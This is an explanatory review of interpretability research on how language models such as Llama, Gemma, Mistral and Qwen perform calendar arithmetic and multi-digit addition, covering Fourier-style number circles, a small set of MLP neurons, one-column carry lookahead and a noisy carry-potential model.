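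There was good reason to expect a different method, because Joshua Engels and colleagues had shown that language models place the months on a circle. Each month is 30° further round than the last, so August is at 240° and adding six months means adding 180°. The total is 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or February. This would be the Clock algorithm with P = 12, and it would never produce the number 14.

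The model's errors suggest that it does not add by moving around a circle, where four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Feucht and colleagues tested months, weekdays and hours of the day, with offsets of up to two full cycles. With January counted as 1, the model answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55.0 per cent of those with larger sums. For hours, accuracy fell from 100 to 60.6 per cent when the answer passed midnight. The model was also poor at sums that explicitly asked for a remainder modulo 7, 12 or 24.

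### Distributed alignment search

Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole vector. By the time the model combines "six" and "August", the vector at the last token contains both, so replacing it changes both. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a small part of the vector that contains only one of them.

The researchers first write down a simple model of the task, with three variables: the starting month, the offset and the resulting month. They then take two prompts, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October". If only the starting month moves from the second prompt to the first, the answer should be December, two months after October. DAS trains a matrix R to make this happen:

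new vector = h + R (Rᵀ h′ − Rᵀ h)

Here h is the vector from the first prompt and h′ is the vector from the second. The k columns of R are perpendicular directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The formula replaces the part of h along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R but not the language model.

Interchange accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the predicted answer. Feucht and colleagues trained a separate R for each task, variable and layer, both before and after the layer's MLP. They used 3,584 pairs for training and 512 for testing, with k no larger than 16. The best results at layer 18, in per cent, were:

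| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

After the layer 18 MLP, the two inputs are no longer cleanly separable, and interchange accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points. The offset reaches the last token around layer 15 and the starting point soon after, so this MLP is the first place where the evidence shows the model combining them into a result. In plain addition, the two operands are harder to separate before the MLP, but the result appears at the same place.

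A trained search can find directions that work only for the prompts it has seen. The test pairs were new, but the model answers only about 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly, so nearly all the individual prompts in them must also have appeared in training pairs. Experiments that transfer information between tasks are a stricter test.

The twelve-month circle is also missing at the last token when the result first becomes available. Probes find the circle at the token "August" throughout the network, but they cannot find it reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the result appears.

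### Moving a sum from one task to another

If the model computes 14 before answering February, a 14 taken from an ordinary sum should also lead it to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by taking the vector from "6 + 8 =" after layer 18 and patching it into month questions, changing only the directions that DAS had found for the results of the two tasks. The model should then answer February whatever the question was. On each of the three kinds of question, it gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. For months, it did about as well as it does on ordinary questions with sums of the same size.

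They also patched in the other direction, from month questions into unrelated sums. The vector from "six months after August" should make the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. It also distinguished sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21, which both lead to September. A twelve-month circle could not distinguish them, because they have the same position on it.

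The same experiment suggests that many of the model's wrong answers to month questions arise after the addition, when it has to convert the sum into a month. For example, October is month 10, so adding twenty months gives 30, which the model must convert into June. When Feucht and colleagues patched month questions that the model had answered incorrectly into additions, the correct sum appeared in 63 per cent of interventions, close to the rate for month questions in general. They did not study how the model does this conversion.

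The weekday results are harder to explain. Patching a weekday question into an addition gave a number 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 and not 1. The results of a later experiment were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, but they are more confident that it uses the same neurons for weekdays as for the other tasks.

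### Circles with periods of ten, not twelve

To find out how the model represents the 14, Feucht and colleagues trained Fourier probes on ordinary additions. For every period T up to 150, two linear probes predicted sin(2π(a + b)/T) and cos(2π(a + b)/T) from the vector at "=". The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For longer periods, the signal was strong but spread over many neighbouring values. From these they chose 50 and 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10.

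With the same probes, the vectors for questions about months, weekdays and hours again formed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. On a calendar circle of period 12, 14 and 2 would both be at 60°, but on a circle of period 10, 14 is at 144° and 2 is at 72°.

These periods may also explain the answers that were 100 too high. After patching from "six months after August", the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions, because the sums are small. As in GPT-J's helix, numbers 100 apart have the same position on every circle. Any information remaining in the receiving prompt about the size of its own sum could then raise the probability of 114. If so, this effect should be strongest when that sum is above 100.

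Levy and Geva's digit circles would not require periods of 20 and 50, but those circles describe single numbers, and the model may represent sums differently. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to this model's answers also lacked both periods, which may partly explain why it fitted poorly.

To check that the model uses these circles, the researchers changed them and watched the answer. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. To steer the model to 6, they calculated the vector's current distance r from the centre of each circle and moved it to

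(α r cos(2π × 6/T), α r sin(2π × 6/T))

The answer should then be June. Averaged over all prompts, the probability moved to the intended month, and the method also worked for hours, weekdays and additions. The probes were trained without any calendar questions, so these results are good evidence that the tasks share a representation.

But steering worked only with α = 10, which puts the vector ten times as far from the centre as normal. Success also varied greatly between prompts. Steering mostly worked on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January", so other information in the vector or in later layers must also influence the answer. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because steering had to be so strong.

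### The 28 neurons

For a neuron in Llama's gated MLPs, the two readings of the residual stream are g · h and u · h:

neuron's output = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d

The vectors g and u determine what the neuron responds to, and d is the fixed vector it adds. SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero.

To find the neurons that produce the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's d lies in the directions that DAS had found for the result:

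score = length of the part of d in those directions / length of d

Addition had 16 such directions, so a random vector would score about 0.06. Only 28 of the roughly 14,000 neurons in the layer scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. The same threshold gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All of these except one hours neuron were among the 28 for addition.

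The team then set either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero. For calendar questions, the table covers offsets of up to one cycle:

| Task | Normal accuracy (%) | Only the 28 left | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 |

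Nearly everything the layer 18 MLP contributes to these tasks comes from the 28 neurons. The tests left the rest of the network intact, and it still got 24.1 per cent of additions right without these neurons, so other layers must also contribute. When only the 28 were kept in the MLP, most of the new errors in addition were on sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

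The 28 neurons also matter when questions are worded differently. On prompts about which month a birthday would fall in, setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 50.8 to 34.1 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 51.5 per cent.

Each of the 28 neurons is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Its output vector lies mainly in the plane of the circle with the same period, and neurons with different periods write in directions at right angles to one another. The neurons therefore divide into clusters, each of which adds on its own circle. For 6 + 8, the results are:

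| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° |

Each neuron in a cluster adds an arrow in its own direction, with a length that depends on the neuron's activity. These arrows add up to one that points roughly to the answer, so no single neuron has to supply the right position. For "four hours after 18:00", the clusters for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 all pointed to 22, while those for 50 and 100 were almost inactive.

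The cluster for period 2 has two neurons. Neuron 10297 is active when one number is even and the other odd, and neuron 1712 is active when both are even. They push the vector in opposite directions. When the researchers removed only these two neurons, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

### Multiplication inside a neuron

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the operands in GPT-J. Llama's gated neurons show how this can happen. For calendar questions, Feucht and colleagues classify about 17 of the 28 neurons as split, meaning that g responds mainly to one input and u to the other. In neuron 8887, which belongs to the cluster for period 5, g is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and u is high when the offset leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. For 15:00 plus six hours, g and u are both high, so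 their product is also high.

If both readings were pure waves, with peaks at p and q, a school identity would give

cos(w(a − p)) × cos(w(b − q)) = ½ cos(w(a + b − p − q)) + ½ cos(w(a − b − p + q))

The first term on the right is useful because it is a wave in the sum of the operands. The second term depends on their difference and is unwanted, but other neurons in the cluster can cancel it. In the Clock's identity for cos(w(a + b)), subtracting the product of the two sines cancels this term. The real neurons only approximate this scheme, because SiLU suppresses negative values.

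Gating therefore gives Llama a direct way to do the multiplication that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza of Zhong and colleagues, but this does not prove that Llama uses the Clock. In plain addition, none of the 28 neurons is split, because both of each neuron's readings respond to both operands. Nobody has derived the sum from the neurons' weights.

The evidence is also limited to one layer of one model, and Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently. *Convergent Evolution* showed that usable remainders are common, but a model could have the same circles and still spread the addition over many layers, as GPT-J seems to do.

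### Waves, rules and tables

Imagine a neuron that is most active when the sum leaves remainder 4 after division by 5, as 14 does. Researchers have described neurons and features like this in three ways:

| Account | What the neuron responds to | What its output does |
|---|---|---|
| Helix and Clock | a wave in a + b with period 5 | helps to set a position on a circle |
| Bag of heuristics | the rule "the answer leaves remainder 4" | raises the logits of 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on |
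| Attribution graph | diagonal stripes on an operand plot | activates later features for the sum |

For such a neuron, the first two descriptions are compatible. Nikankin and colleagues labeled neurons using only the problems with the highest values. A wave of period 5 that peaks at remainder 4 has its highest values on exactly the problems that fit the rule, so it would receive a perfect score. Similarly, a wave of period 100 that peaks between 64 and 65 would match the rule "the answer's tens digit is 6". Their example neuron for that rule raises the tokens 164, 163 and 464 most, as such a wave would.

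This could apply to many of the neurons in Llama-3-8B. Of the 2,304 labels from Naganna and colleagues, 808 concern digit patterns in the answer, 596 concern its remainder, and 387 concern its range. Ranges are harder to explain as waves. A neuron for answers from 240 to 270 would need to stay inactive at 155 and 355, but a wave of period 100 that peaks at 255 also peaks at those two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism. Range neurons could supply information that the circles lack, such as whether an answer is 14 or 114.

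Split neurons resemble the lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neuron 8887 responds to a particular pair of remainders, much as the "_6 + _9" feature responds to a particular pair of last digits. Unlike that feature, the neuron is part of the model itself, so it cannot be an artefact of a transcoder. However, a complete table for period 5 would need 25 entries, one for each pair of remainders, and Llama's cluster has only six neurons. That is enough for the Clock, which needs four products to obtain both coordinates of the sum. This favours waves over a lookup table, at least in layer 18, although the threshold may have missed some neurons.

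Different neurons can also carry out the same general plan in toy models. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that Clock and Pizza networks both narrow down the answer with several approximate remainders. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders after division by numbers with no common factor. Llama's periods do share factors, so some of its circles repeat information that others contain, which may make the answer more robust to noise.

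The 28 neurons weaken the claim that Llama's heuristics are an unordered collection. They work in clusters, several tasks use them, and the direction of each neuron's output can be interpreted only in combination with the others. But Nikankin and colleagues studied thousands of neurons, from layer 16 to the end of the network. Both accounts could plausibly be right if neurons in layer 18 construct the sum and many of the later ones translate it into logits, as in GPT-J. To test this, researchers would have to change the circles in layer 18 and check whether the later heuristic neurons respond as expected from their labels.

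The accounts still make different predictions about individual neurons. A wave of period 5 that peaks at remainder 4 should be weakly active at remainders 3 and 0 and strongly negative at 1 and 2, while a neuron that follows a rule should respond the same way to all four. Reversing the signs of the 28 neurons does more damage than setting them to zero, but this result fits both accounts. It would be expected if the neurons' negative values carry information, and also if the neurons follow simple rules, because reversing them would make them count against the right answer instead of for it.

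The model's errors could be a clearer test of whether it looks up sums in a table or adds on circles. A faulty table entry for 6 and 9 should harm 36 + 59 and 76 + 19 but not 38 + 57, which also sums to 95 but has different last digits. A fault in the position of the sum on the circles should affect all three.

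## Three-digit sums: looking one digit ahead for the carry

Unlike Llama-3.1-8B, models with single-digit tokens, such as Mistral-7B and Gemma, have to write the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer before the other two. For 255 + 149, which is 404, the first pass has to output a 4, although the hundreds digits add up to only 3. The units sum to 14 and carry a 1 into the tens, which then sum to 10 and carry a 1 into the hundreds. In reversed addition, where the units digit is written first, the carry moves in the same direction as the writing, so *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests it separately.

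Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that pretrained models take a shortcut by using only the next column to the right to determine whether a digit receives a carry.

### When one column is enough

In these four sums, the hundreds digits always add up to 3:

| Sum | Tens, raw sum | Units, raw sum | Answer | Does the tens column settle the hundreds digit? |
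|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 + 139 | 8 | 14 | 394 | yes, 3 |
| 255 + 143 | 9 | 8 | 398 | no, 3 or 4 |
| 255 + 149 | 9 | 14 | 404 | no, 3 or 4 |
| 255 + 153 | 10 | 8 | 408 | yes, 4 |

The units affect the carry from the tens to the hundreds only when the tens digits sum to 9. The shortcut ignores the units, so it can't determine the carry in that case.

For k operands, let t be the raw sum of the next column. The largest carry that can enter that column from the units is

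c_max = ⌊9k / 10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The carry out of the column is then at least ⌊t / 10⌋ and at most ⌊(t + c_max) / 10⌋. Under the rule, a model uses this value when the two agree and picks one of them at random when they differ. With two operands, c_max is 1, and they differ only when t is 9.

### Five kinds of carry

To test the rule, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums, which differ in where carries arise. An early version of the study used Gemma-7B, and a revised version used two Gemma-2 models instead. The table gives the percentage of correct hundreds digits:

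| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens not 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Units carry, tens do not | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Tens carry directly | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Tens sum to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77 | 81 | 68 | 94 | 100 |
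| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71 | 86 | 75 | 80 | 100 |

The single-digit models make nearly all their errors in the last two rows, as the rule predicts. The errors in the last row are especially good evidence for the rule, because those sums involve no carrying and a person would find them easy.

However, the rule also predicts about 50 per cent accuracy in these two rows, and every model does better. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B reaches 94 per cent on cascading carries because it tends to add a carry in ambiguous cases. That tendency should make it fail on the sums in the last row, but it gets 80 per cent of those right. A model that used only the hundreds and tens digits would treat both kinds of sum the same way, so its two accuracies should add up to about 100. The actual totals are 143 for Gemma-2-2B, 148 for Mistral-7B, 167 for Gemma-7B and 174 for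 Gemma-2-9B. These models must therefore use some information about the units digits when they produce the hundreds digit, though not enough to be reliable.

After a wrong first digit, the later digits are often wrong too. For 246 + 155, which is 401, a model that has written 3 tends to continue to 391 rather than 301. For 256 + 142, which is 398, a model that has written 4 tends to give 400. Baeumel and colleagues explain both errors as the model keeping its answer close to the true sum. The 391 could equally come from dropping the units carry, but 400 is hard to get by adding columns, since the tens digits add to 9 and the units digits to 8.

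On 5,000 random sums, Gemma-7B got 97.1 per cent of hundreds digits right and Mistral-7B 94.6 per cent. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should achieve 97.4 per cent, because it fails half the time when the raw sum is 9, which is one of 19 possible values. But 9 is the most common value, produced by 10 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the rule would score 95.0 per cent on random digits. The 97.4 per cent figure is close to the models' accuracy partly by luck, because it underestimates how often a raw sum of 9 occurs but overestimates how often the models get those sums wrong.

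### More than two operands

Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible, so more raw column sums leave the next carry undecided. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28 and the units can carry anything from 0 to 3, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3. A model that looks only one column ahead therefore cannot tell whether the answer begins with 8 or 9. The units add up to 21, which carries 2 and brings the tens total to 30, so the carry into the hundreds is 3 and the answer is 901.

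For four operands, the rule is uncertain at 9 of the 37 possible raw sums: 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. Baeumel and colleagues made the same calculation for up to eleven operands and compared it with the accuracy of the first digit that each model wrote. (When the answer is above 999, that is the thousands digit, and the rule looks at the hundreds column.) They again treated all raw sums as equally likely. If the digits are random, the last digit of a raw sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and the rule is uncertain for c_max of those ten values, so its expected accuracy is 1 − c_max/20. All figures except the largest carry are percentages:

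| Operands | Largest carry | Rule, as published | Rule, random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 97.4 | 95 | 94.6 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 92.8 | 90 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 87.8 | 85 | 79.2 | 83.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 82.6 | 80 | 72.3 | 80.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 77.3 | 75 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| 7 | 6 | 71.9 | 70 | 50.7 | 35.7 |
| 8 | 7 | 66.4 | 65 | 43.6 | 15.8 |
| 9 | 8 | 61.0 | 60 | 29.6 | 11.6 |
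| 10 | 9 | 55.5 | 55 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 9 | 54.0 | 55 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

(The published formula gives 55.0 for eleven operands, so the 54.0 is probably a slip.)

Measured accuracy falls at roughly the predicted rate for sums of up to five operands, then drops far below the prediction. Baeumel and colleagues therefore treat the rule as an upper limit on accuracy, and suspect that models see few sums of eight or more numbers in training. The fit was closer when the prompt included one solved example.

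A model could still do better than this rule with one column of lookahead, because some carries are more likely than others. When four random digits are added in the units column, the carry is 1 or 2 about 91 per cent of the time. A model that always chose the more probable outcome would get about 95 per cent of hundreds digits right with four operands, and about 92 per cent with eleven. The steep decline must therefore have another cause besides the short lookahead, such as a failure to use the likely size of the carry.

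### What the probes can and cannot rule out

Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the vector at the last token, just before the model writes the hundreds digit. They trained the probes on 4,500 two-number sums and tested them on 500. In Mistral-7B and the Gemma models, the probes read the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less well. Accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24 per cent in every layer, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. In Llama-3-8B, the probes could read all three digits, as must be possible if the model is about to output them together.

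To write the hundreds digit correctly, the only information a model needs from the units column is whether it carries. That reveals little about the units digit of the answer. If the column carries, the most likely digit is 0, and if it doesn't, the most likely digit is 9. Guessing on that basis succeeds 19 per cent of the time. Baeumel and colleagues take the low figure for the units as evidence that the single-digit models don't use that column, but a model could represent the units carry perfectly and still produce probe results like these. A probe trained on the units carry itself would have been a better test.

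### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

A rule about columns makes most sense if the model handles the columns separately. The neuron groups for units, tens and hundreds in *Modular Arithmetic*, by an overlapping team, suggest that it does. To find the neurons for each column, the researchers ran 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions without carries or borrows. For each neuron and column, they calculated a Fisher score:

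F = Σ n(c) × (μ(c) − μ)² / Σ n(c) × σ²(c)

Here c is a pair of digits in that column, such as 7 and 1 in the units of 347 + 231, and n(c) is the number of problems with that pair. The neuron's activation has mean μ(c) and variance σ²(c) on those problems, and mean μ over all problems. The score is high if the activation depends on the digits in that column and little else. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the thresholds for joining a group were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds.

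These thresholds are fairly permissive, which helps explain why the groups are so large. A score of 0.6 means that the units digits account for only 37.5 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. At thresholds of 0.7 or more, the groups for different columns share less than 2 per cent of their neurons.

The main evidence comes from swapping a group's activations between two problems that had one operand in common and differed in every digit of the other. The table shows how often the model's answer changed in the targeted digit alone, in per cent, with Llama-3-8B's addition results for comparison:

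| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama-3-70B | addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

All three models write these answers as single tokens. When a swap produced an answer that combined digits from the two problems, it was usually the intended combination. For the hundreds group in Llama-3-8B, the swap raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.23 to 45.79 per cent.

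The separation is far from clean, though. Swapping the units group in Llama-3-8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 78.9 percentage points but raised the probability of the intended answer by only 30.9. About 30 points went to numbers that were not a combination of the two answers' digits. The researchers also tried seven thresholds for each group and reported the best, which favours their hypothesis. In Llama-3-70B, most swaps left the answer unchanged or produced the wrong one.

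### How the carry gets from one column to the next

The researchers had found the neurons using problems without carries, so they tested carrying separately. In Llama-3-8B, they replaced the units group's activations on 347 + 231, which is 578, with those from 347 + 415, which is 762. The units in the second problem sum to 12, so if the group also passed on the carry, the answer should become 582. However, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. Swapping the tens group to introduce a carry into the hundreds had a similar result. *Modular Arithmetic* concludes that each group writes only its own digit and that some other mechanism handles the carry.

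In Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, the hundreds group includes 70 to 90 per cent of the neurons in each layer after the operands arrive, which is unsurprising because the model is about to write only the hundreds digit. The model also has a sizeable tens group in layers 28 to 31 but no units group. These tens neurons do pass on a carry. When Baeumel and colleagues ran 347 + 231 with the tens group's activations from 347 + 482, in which the tens carry, the probability of a 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of a 6 rose by 48.8.

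The two results are compatible because the models write different numbers of digits per pass. Llama-3-8B writes the tens digit in the same pass as the hundreds digit, so its tens neurons affect the answer directly. Gemma-2-9B doesn't write the tens digit until the next pass, so when it writes the hundreds digit, the tens column matters only for its carry.

The experiment is the best evidence for a lookahead of one column, but it does not show that the lookahead is limited to one column. In the problems used to find the neurons, the units never affected the hundreds digit, so the search could not have identified a neuron that responded only when the units column carried. The absence of a units group therefore does not mean that Gemma-2-9B does not use that column.

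### Models with three-digit tokens

Llama-3-8B got at least 99 per cent of the hundreds digits right in all five sets of sums, because it works out the whole answer in one pass. Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums to make it look ahead across tokens. It reads and writes these numbers in groups of three digits, so it has to write the first three digits of the answer before the last three.

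In 111,721 + 111,435, the hundreds digits sum to 11 and carry directly into the thousands, so looking one column ahead is enough. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds digits sum to 9, and a carry from the tens cascades through them into the thousands, so the model would have to look two columns ahead. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply on sums with cascading carries. Llama-3-70B's accuracy on that digit was 79 per cent without carries, 67 per cent with a direct carry and 48 per cent with a cascading one.

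This suggests that larger tokens move the problem without removing it. But Llama-3-70B got each digit right only 70 to 79 per cent of the time even on sums without carries, so something else was also going wrong. The six-digit tests also lack sums in which the hundreds add up to 9 and nothing carries, so we can't tell whether the models lack information about the tens or tend not to carry.

### A mechanism or a summary of the errors?

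The rule describes well which two-number sums are hard, but less well how often models fail on them. Evidence that single-digit models have some access to the units also counts against a strict limit of one column. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a few attention heads in the middle layers of Mistral-7B that control carrying, each for carries of a different length. They raised the model's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2 to 38 per cent by intervening as it ran. If some heads handle longer carries, models may be limited by how reliably those heads work.

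A rough estimate of the remaining digits would produce similar errors. If the tens column sums to 9, the operands' last two digits add up to between 90 and 108, close to the 100 needed for a carry. In 255 + 149 they make 104, and in 255 + 143 they make 98. A model that estimated these totals with an error of a few units would often choose the wrong hundreds digit, even though it took both columns into account. The same applies to Llama's six-digit sums, where 382 + 634 is 1,016, just above the 1,000 needed for a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) develops a continuous account of carrying along these lines.

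The two explanations differ on sums such as 250 + 140 and 256 + 142. Both sums have a tens column of 9 and no carry, so they should be equally hard under a strict one-column rule. An estimate should make the first much easier, because 50 + 40 is 90, while 56 + 42 is 98, which is close to the 100 needed for a carry. Baeumel and colleagues' sets mix such sums, so their overall accuracies cannot distinguish the two explanations.

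Either way, the limit is probably due largely to training. The small transformers that sort columns into "carry", "no carry" and "undecided" resolve long cascades exactly before writing the leading digit. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that large pretrained models lack a systematic method because their training data didn't require one, whereas a small model trained on multiplication in a suitable format represents the carry explicitly. In random three-digit addition, a carry cascades from the units into the hundreds only 4.5 per cent of the time, so a language model loses little accuracy by handling such cases badly.

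## Ten-digit sums: the carry as a noisy estimate

If a model only estimates the sum of the columns to the right, it should make most of its mistakes when that sum is close to a point where the carry changes. *The Shape of Addition* tests this on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and single-digit tokens. The researchers gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and asked for only the answer. Just before the model wrote each digit, they recorded its vector after the last layer. They stopped at the first wrong digit, so all the digits before each recorded one were correct.

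### The carry potential

The carry potential combines everything to the right of column k into one number:

Φ(k) = r(k−1)/10 + r(k−2)/100 + r(k−3)/1000 + …

As before, r is a column's raw sum. The carry into column k is Φ(k) rounded down.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 before carrying and the units digits to 11, so the potential at the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The same potential comes from adding the last two digits of each number and dividing by 100, since (23 + 92 + 36) / 100 = 1.51. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the model should write 6, the first digit of 651.

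In a sum of three numbers, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2. A potential of 1.51 is in the middle of the range for a carry of 1. The potentials for the hundreds digits of 255 + 143 and 255 + 149 are 0.98 and 1.04, which are close to the threshold of 1, so a model that looks only one digit ahead would have to guess the carry.

### Clusters and the paths between them

The researchers plotted the vectors, each with 2,560 values, in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The points formed ten clusters, one for each value of the digit the model was about to write. This is unsurprising, because the last vector determines the logits.

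A column whose raw sum ends in 1 gives the digit 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the carry is 0, 1 or 2. The vectors for these columns formed a path through the clusters for 1, 2 and 3, and their position along it followed the carry potential. Within a cluster, vectors with a potential near 0.9 lay closer to the next cluster than those near 0.1. Each last digit of the raw sum had a similar path, although the paths didn't continue smoothly from the cluster for 9 to the cluster for 0.

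Most errors occurred when the vector lay in a gap between clusters. Two neighbouring digits have similar logits there, so a small shift along the path changes the output digit by one. At the fifth digit of the answer, 657 of the model's 705 errors were off by one.

UMAP can create patterns that are not in the data, so the researchers tried other methods. PCA showed the clusters but not the paths, probably because its first two directions captured only 18 per cent of the variation. Another mapping method, t-SNE, showed both. Distances measured in all 2,560 dimensions also followed the carry potential, so the paths are probably real.

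This account assumes that the model adds the column's own digits correctly and gets only the carry wrong. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, a probe recovered the exact raw sum, from 0 to 27, with 89.35 per cent accuracy. When the probe failed on a wrong output, the vector usually lay away from the paths. A minority of the model's errors therefore seem to have another cause.

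### How often a noisy estimate fails

*The Shape of Addition* treats the model's estimate as the true potential plus normally distributed noise ε with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model then rounds the estimate down to get the carry.

Let d be the fractional part of Φ. The carry comes out too low if ε is below −d, and too high if ε is at least 1 − d. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, then

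P(error) = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

Suppose σ is 0.1. At a potential of 0.95, the threshold at 1 is half a standard deviation away. Q(0.5) is about 0.31 and the other term is negligible, so the model wrongly carries about 31 per cent of the time. At 0.50, both thresholds are five standard deviations away, and the model fails less than once in a million.

The measured rate of off-by-one errors had this shape, with peaks near potentials of 1 and 2 and low points about halfway between. The best fit gave a noise level of about 0.05 and explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate. With four numbers the fitted noise rose to 0.12, and with five to 0.25. The formula then gives these error rates, in per cent:

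| Potential | Three numbers (σ = 0.05) | Four numbers (σ = 0.12) | Five numbers (σ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 21.3 |
| 0.90 | 2.3 | 20.2 | 34.5 |
| 0.95 | 15.9 | 33.8 | 42.1 |

When the model adds five numbers, it can make errors at any potential. The researchers suggest that attention becomes less precise when it has to gather more digits, but they did not test this.

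One reported failure is on the 12-digit sum 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401. The digits below the millions place add up to 899,060, so the potential is 0.90 and nothing should carry. The millions digits add up to 18, so the correct digit is 8, but the model wrote 9.

The fitted noise is too low to explain how often Qwen3-4B fails. If every fractional part is equally likely, the formula's average error rate is about 0.8σ per digit, or 4 per cent when σ is 0.05. Ten such digits in a row would all be right about 66 per cent of the time. The same calculation for the other models that the researchers tested gives mixed results:

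| Model | Digits per number | Fitted noise | Answers fully correct, predicted (%) | Answers fully correct, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.05 | 66 | 28.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 0.07 | 56 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 0.05 | 61 | 56.3 |

The formula therefore predicts where errors occur better than how many there are. The noise may vary between columns, in which case a single bell curve would underestimate how often large misjudgements occur. The first and last digits of the answer also had different error patterns from the rest.

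The shape of the curve does not prove that the model computes a continuous estimate, because a model that looked only one column ahead would make errors in similar places.

### Steering and correcting the model

To test the paths by intervention, the researchers chose the path for raw sums ending in 3. They took the average vector for a correct 4 with a carry of 1 and the average for a correct 5 with a carry of 2, and calculated the direction from one to the other:

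direction = (average for 5 − average for 4) / length of the difference

They then added α times this direction to the vectors from four sums and recorded the value of α at which the output switched between 4 and 5:

| Potential | Correct digit | Model's digit | α at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two errors needed a smaller push than the two correct answers, which is direct evidence that those errors were close calls but weak evidence that the model uses a carry potential. In the last layer, any direction from the cluster for 4 to the cluster for 5 would raise the logit of 5, whatever that direction represented. Changing the potential around layer 24 would be a stronger test, because probes could read the raw sum and the carry there.

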